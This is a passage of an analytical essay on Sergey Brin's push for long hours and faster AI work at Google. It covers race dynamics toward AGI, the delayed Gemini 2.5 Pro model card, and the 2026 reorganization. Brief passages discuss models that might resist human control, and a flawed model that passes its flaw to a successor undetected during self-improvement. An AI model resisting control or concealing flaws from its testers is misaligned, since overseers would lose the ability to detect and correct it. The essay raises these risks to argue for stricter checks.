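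The testimony closest to Brin's claim comes from a Google DeepMind engineer, who told Nolan in 2026 of "pushing 60-hour weeks for quite a long time" because there was so much to do. The engineer also said that telling people to work such weeks constantly "usually doesn't work that well, and people do burn out". The engineer praised Brin as "incredibly hands-on", so the criticism doesn't look like a grudge.

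That account comes from one anonymous engineer. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), current and former employees said that burnout also came from trailing competitors and from Google's contract with the Pentagon. Google disputed that low morale was holding back its models. It said that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that over 90% of people offered AI jobs there accepted. Those figures suggest that the company could still attract and keep people, but they don't show how well exhausted employees worked.

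### What an extra hour yields with AI agents

Since the memo, engineers have handed much of their programming to AI agents, which write and test code with little supervision. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to TweakTown. An hour of work now produces more code on average, but Brin's claim depends on how much engineers get done after the fiftieth hour of the week.

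People with AI tools seem to work longer days. Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reported an analysis of 9,140 office workers by ActivTrak, a software vendor, in which AI users' working days were up to 90 minutes longer. This may be because people with heavier workloads are more likely to use AI. Fortune (2026) reported earlier ActivTrak data in which the average stretch of uninterrupted work had become 9% shorter, though focused time had been declining for three years.

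An eight-month study at an American technology company, also described by TweakTown, gives a more likely mechanism. Employees using AI worked faster, then took on more tasks and let work spread into their free time. Checking the AI's output added to their workload.

AI agents could make an extra hour of work more or less valuable. An engineer who directs several agents at once may get far more done in a late evening, while one whose agents run overnight has less reason to stay. These figures don't show which effect is larger. But if agents write the code and people mostly review it and make decisions, people will spend more of the last hours of a long week on judgment, the part of the work that fatigue is most likely to harm.

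## Whether the race justified the push

Brin argues for hurrying because he thinks AGI will come through takeoff and that code therefore matters most. If he is right, Google's engineers should use Gemini to build Gemini. Rivals are doing the same with their own models, so Google has to do it faster.

The last step is the assumption that a lead matters more in this contest than in an ordinary one. Suppose one company is three months behind another and both follow the same path. If AI ability doubles every six months, the follower always has about 71% of the leader's ability. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month, the same three-month gap leaves the follower with 12.5%. A company that expects this has a strong reason to avoid being even slightly behind when self-improvement starts.

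But a follower can also close the gap by copying published methods or hiring the leader's researchers. In July 2026 Axios reported that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had left Google for OpenAI, and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at DeepMind, had left for Anthropic.

### Arguments for and against racing

A company that falls behind loses much of its say over how the technology is built, because other developers copy the leader's methods and governments ask the leader what is feasible. Anthropic has long defended its own work on powerful models with a similar argument, that developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. The argument only justifies Google's push if Google would handle AGI better than whoever would otherwise get there first. Brin didn't argue that in the memo, which was about winning and didn't say what Google would do differently if it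 won.

But every competitor can reason the same way. In a 2015 email that later became public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They co-founded OpenAI that year. OpenAI's ChatGPT later alarmed Google and helped bring Brin back, and in his memo Brin gave faster competition as the reason to speed up again. Each company responded to a real threat in a way that threatened the others.

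Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modeled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the precipice*. In their model, each team has a level of ability and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI turns out safe, and a disaster harms everyone. Teams take less care when there are more competitors and when they would hate to see a rival win. They can also take less care when they know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a little less care would put it ahead.

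Careful checks matter most during self-improvement, the stage at which Brin most wanted speed. If engineers use a flawed model to write and test its successor, the flaw may carry over, and the model may fail to detect it in testing. People also have less time to notice the flaw when each generation arrives sooner.

Google says it can be both fast and rigorous. In February 2026 Hassabis talked to Fortune about returning to a "shipping culture" and described the company's approach as taking "calculated risks". That is a sensible standard, but a company has to test a model before release to calculate the risk, and outsiders can't check the calculation unless the company publishes the results.

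### The weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025, three weeks before the memo, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It had made the promise after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone program. In its new principles, Google instead promised human oversight, due diligence, and respect for international law and human rights.

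Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the new principles in a blog post. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it. Google therefore linked the change to a race between countries rather than between Gemini and ChatGPT. Brin's memo can't have caused the change, since he hadn't yet posted it.

After the change, Google agreed in April 2026 to let the US military use its technology, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal, according to Axios. One of them was Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Google denied that large numbers had left because of the contract. The old pledge might not have ruled out the whole deal, because even in 2018 Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. But it would have given employees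 a written limit to hold the company to.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, a month after the memo, and called it its most intelligent model. It published no model card. Within days it opened the model to users of the free Gemini app.

Critics said this broke two promises. In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports, including safety test results, on all significant new models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google and 15 other companies promised to be open about how they assess severe risks and what part outsiders play in the assessment. Neither promise was legally binding.

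Google replied that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. This is partly reasonable, because a developer may learn things from a limited trial that belong in the final report. But the trial was hardly limited once anyone with a Google account could join.

The six-page model card came on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and gave little detail about safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the documentation "meager" and saw it as part of a race to the bottom. Other specialists objected that the card didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for dealing with severe risks. Google published a fuller version at the end of April.

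In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, whatever its label. Google told Time that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

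Google released a leading model to the public before people could read about its risks, though none of this establishes that it skipped a test. The most likely reason is competition, since Google was then releasing models much faster than a year earlier. Nobody has linked the missing model card to Brin.

### Safety reporting since then

Google's reporting has improved. In November 2025 it published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report assessing the model against the Frontier Safety Framework. For Gemini 4 it published the longer safety and security report described earlier.

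Google's releases have also become more gradual, a marked change from Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company showed Gemini 4 Argon, the first of the Gemini 4 models, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Safety may not be the only reason, because a company short of computing power also has cause to limit how many people use a new model.

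The framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds protections. Google first published it in May 2024 and has revised it since. In September 2025, Google added a level for harmful manipulation and said more about models that might resist human control. One group of levels covers AI research, including the point at which a model could fully automate the work of a team improving AI at Google. This is close to what Brin called takeoff, so Google's safety policy treats the ability he wanted the staff to reach first as a danger.

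The race also creates a weakness in the framework. In the February 2025 version, Google wrote that some protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on what other developers do. Google was honest about the problem, but if every company made its precautions conditional on the others', the least careful one would set the standard for all.

Independent graders rated Google above most of the AI companies they assessed, but rated none of them highly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Google DeepMind a C− in its AI Safety Index of July 2025 and a C in December. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ in December, and most of the other companies got a D. No company scored better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. The graders rely heavily on what companies disclose, so Google's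 grade may have improved partly because it published more.

Competitive pressure therefore probably made Google less open in the spring of 2025, and the damage was at least partly reversible. It is harder to tell from outside whether the pressure also weakened Google's testing.

### How Brin gets his way

Brin told a story on the All-In podcast in May 2025 that helps explain how he influences Google without an executive post. The company had a list of tools that employees could and couldn't use for writing code, and Gemini was among the prohibited ones. Brin, who had just urged the staff to build Gemini with Gemini, argued with the people responsible but failed to persuade them. He then complained to Pichai, who supported him, and Google lifted the ban.

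An ordinary employee could have made the same complaint, but probably not to the chief executive, and not with Brin's voting power. Even Brin's power was limited, since he couldn't cancel the rule on his own and had to know about it before he could object.

In April 2026, The Information reported on a new memo in which Brin told Google DeepMind's engineers that Gemini had fallen behind at agentic coding (coding done by AI agents). "To win the final sprint", he wrote, Google had to close the gap and "make our models the primary developer". He had encouraged staff to code with Gemini in 2025, but now he reportedly required Gemini's engineers to use the company's own agents for complex tasks. Google also formed a special team to improve its models' coding. A spokesperson said the company was seeing "enthusiastic adoption" of its tools.

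Cai reported for Reuters that Brin also spoke to hundreds of employees at a town hall that month and urged Google DeepMind to move faster. Anthropic had just previewed Claude Mythos, a powerful new model. One of Cai's sources said Brin had used his implicit power as a co-founder to steer resources toward particular areas, including recursive self-improvement. If so, he was now going beyond advice and helping to decide how Google used its computing power and staff time.

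### Falling behind on code

Gemini 3 briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025, until Anthropic and OpenAI updated their models. *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro led a widely used ranking in February 2026, four points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and cost less than half as much to run.

Google promised its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, but it missed three release dates and still had not released the model by late September. Three engineers told Fortune that the company had failed to prioritize coding. Dias, citing Bloomberg, wrote that Google had tried to improve the model's coding by changing its training data, with disappointing results. Google stressed that it was releasing many other models quickly and keeping them cheap.

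The first point in Brin's memo was "Code matters most." He had identified the right priority more than a year before the delay, but Google still didn't give it enough resources.

Four people told Reuters that the causes were old and structural. They said Google was short of computing power, and Gemini's several leaders disagreed about how to use it, which left important areas such as coding without enough. Bureaucracy also made Google slower than its rivals to release models. Google declined to comment, though Pichai had told analysts in July that the company was expanding its infrastructure to ease a shortage of TPUs, its own AI chips.

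Other reporting fits this explanation. A Google DeepMind employee who had worked on training models told Axios that the company neglected agentic coding while rushing to protect its search business from ChatGPT. *Google retrasa el lanzamiento de Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Perfil, reports that Google's launches are often delayed because the company is putting AI into Search, Maps and YouTube, so each launch involves many departments.

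Longer hours would have done little about any of this. An engineer who stays until nine at night still has to wait for chips and can't settle a disagreement between two of Gemini's leaders. Brin also asked for clear responsibility and simpler methods in the memo, which did address some of the right problems. But those changes needed someone with authority to carry them out, whereas employees could follow the advice about hours on their own.

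### The August 2026 reorganization

On 5 August 2026, Google gave that authority to fewer people. Hassabis handed daily management of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had overseen the development of Gemini's models for more than a year. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions.

Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's two original technical co-leads, left at the same time. They started a company called Discovery Loop, with Google as an investor, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell by about 4% that day.

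The changes strengthened Brin's position. One source told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. The Financial Times, which spoke to a dozen people familiar with the company, reported that control of Google's AI work was moving from London to California, where Kavukcuoglu ran Gemini's development from a desk next to Brin's. Some of its sources said that senior leaders were frustrated with Hassabis for paying too little attention to commercial needs. The sources cited his decision to make AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning system for predicting protein shapes, freely available.

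The Financial Times also reported that people close to Google denied a serious rift and pointed out that Hassabis had led Gemini's early launches. A friend of Hassabis said he was relieved and excited. He had his own reasons to want the change, since he preferred long-term research to daily management and could stay in London.

Hassabis and Pichai both thought the technology was near. Hassabis stressed care, telling staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that it was "critical that we collectively get the next steps right". Pichai presented the changes as a way to move faster, and could point to more than 950 million people using Gemini each month, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

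Some staff worried that Google DeepMind would lose its freedom to do research unrelated to Gemini. If they are right, the harm may not be apparent for years. Google researchers developed the transformer, on which Gemini depends, without having to meet a chatbot's release schedule.

### Gemini 4's standing

Google released Gemini 4 Argon eight weeks after the reorganization. The model matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index combining many tests of ability and put Google back among the top three developers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The benchmarking firm noted that Google had gone more than seven months without a new model above its Flash class.

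The push that began in April is a more plausible cause of this recovery than the new leadership, because Pichai was already discussing Gemini 4 and its training in July. However, nobody outside Google can separate the push's effect from that of extra chips or better research.

| Date | Google's leading model | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Briefly ahead of its rivals |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | First on the index |
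| July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 3.5 Pro overdue | Behind OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Level with GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | First on the index |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Third on the index |

Coding has improved too. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon came second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a separate index of coding agents. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) highlighted this result because Google had historically done poorly in that area. Gemini 4 Neon then roughly matched Anthropic's best models at about half the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. About 20 months after Brin's memo, Google had come close to what he asked for.

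However, none of these leads lasted. Carbon was first on 28 October, and three weeks later Google's newest model was third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Such short leads make it harder to justify cutting corners on safety. Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card 22 days after releasing the model, and waiting for the card would have delayed the release by about as long as Carbon spent in first place. A company that can return to the lead after seven months without a new flagship hasn't lost its influence over the technology.

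Brin could reply that public rankings measure the wrong thing, because if takeoff comes, the decisive lead will be in the models companies use internally to build the next ones. Outsiders may not see that lead until it is too large to close. That is possible, and it is a good reason for Google to take coding seriously. But outsiders can't test those internal models, so a company relying on this argument has to be stricter with its own checks.
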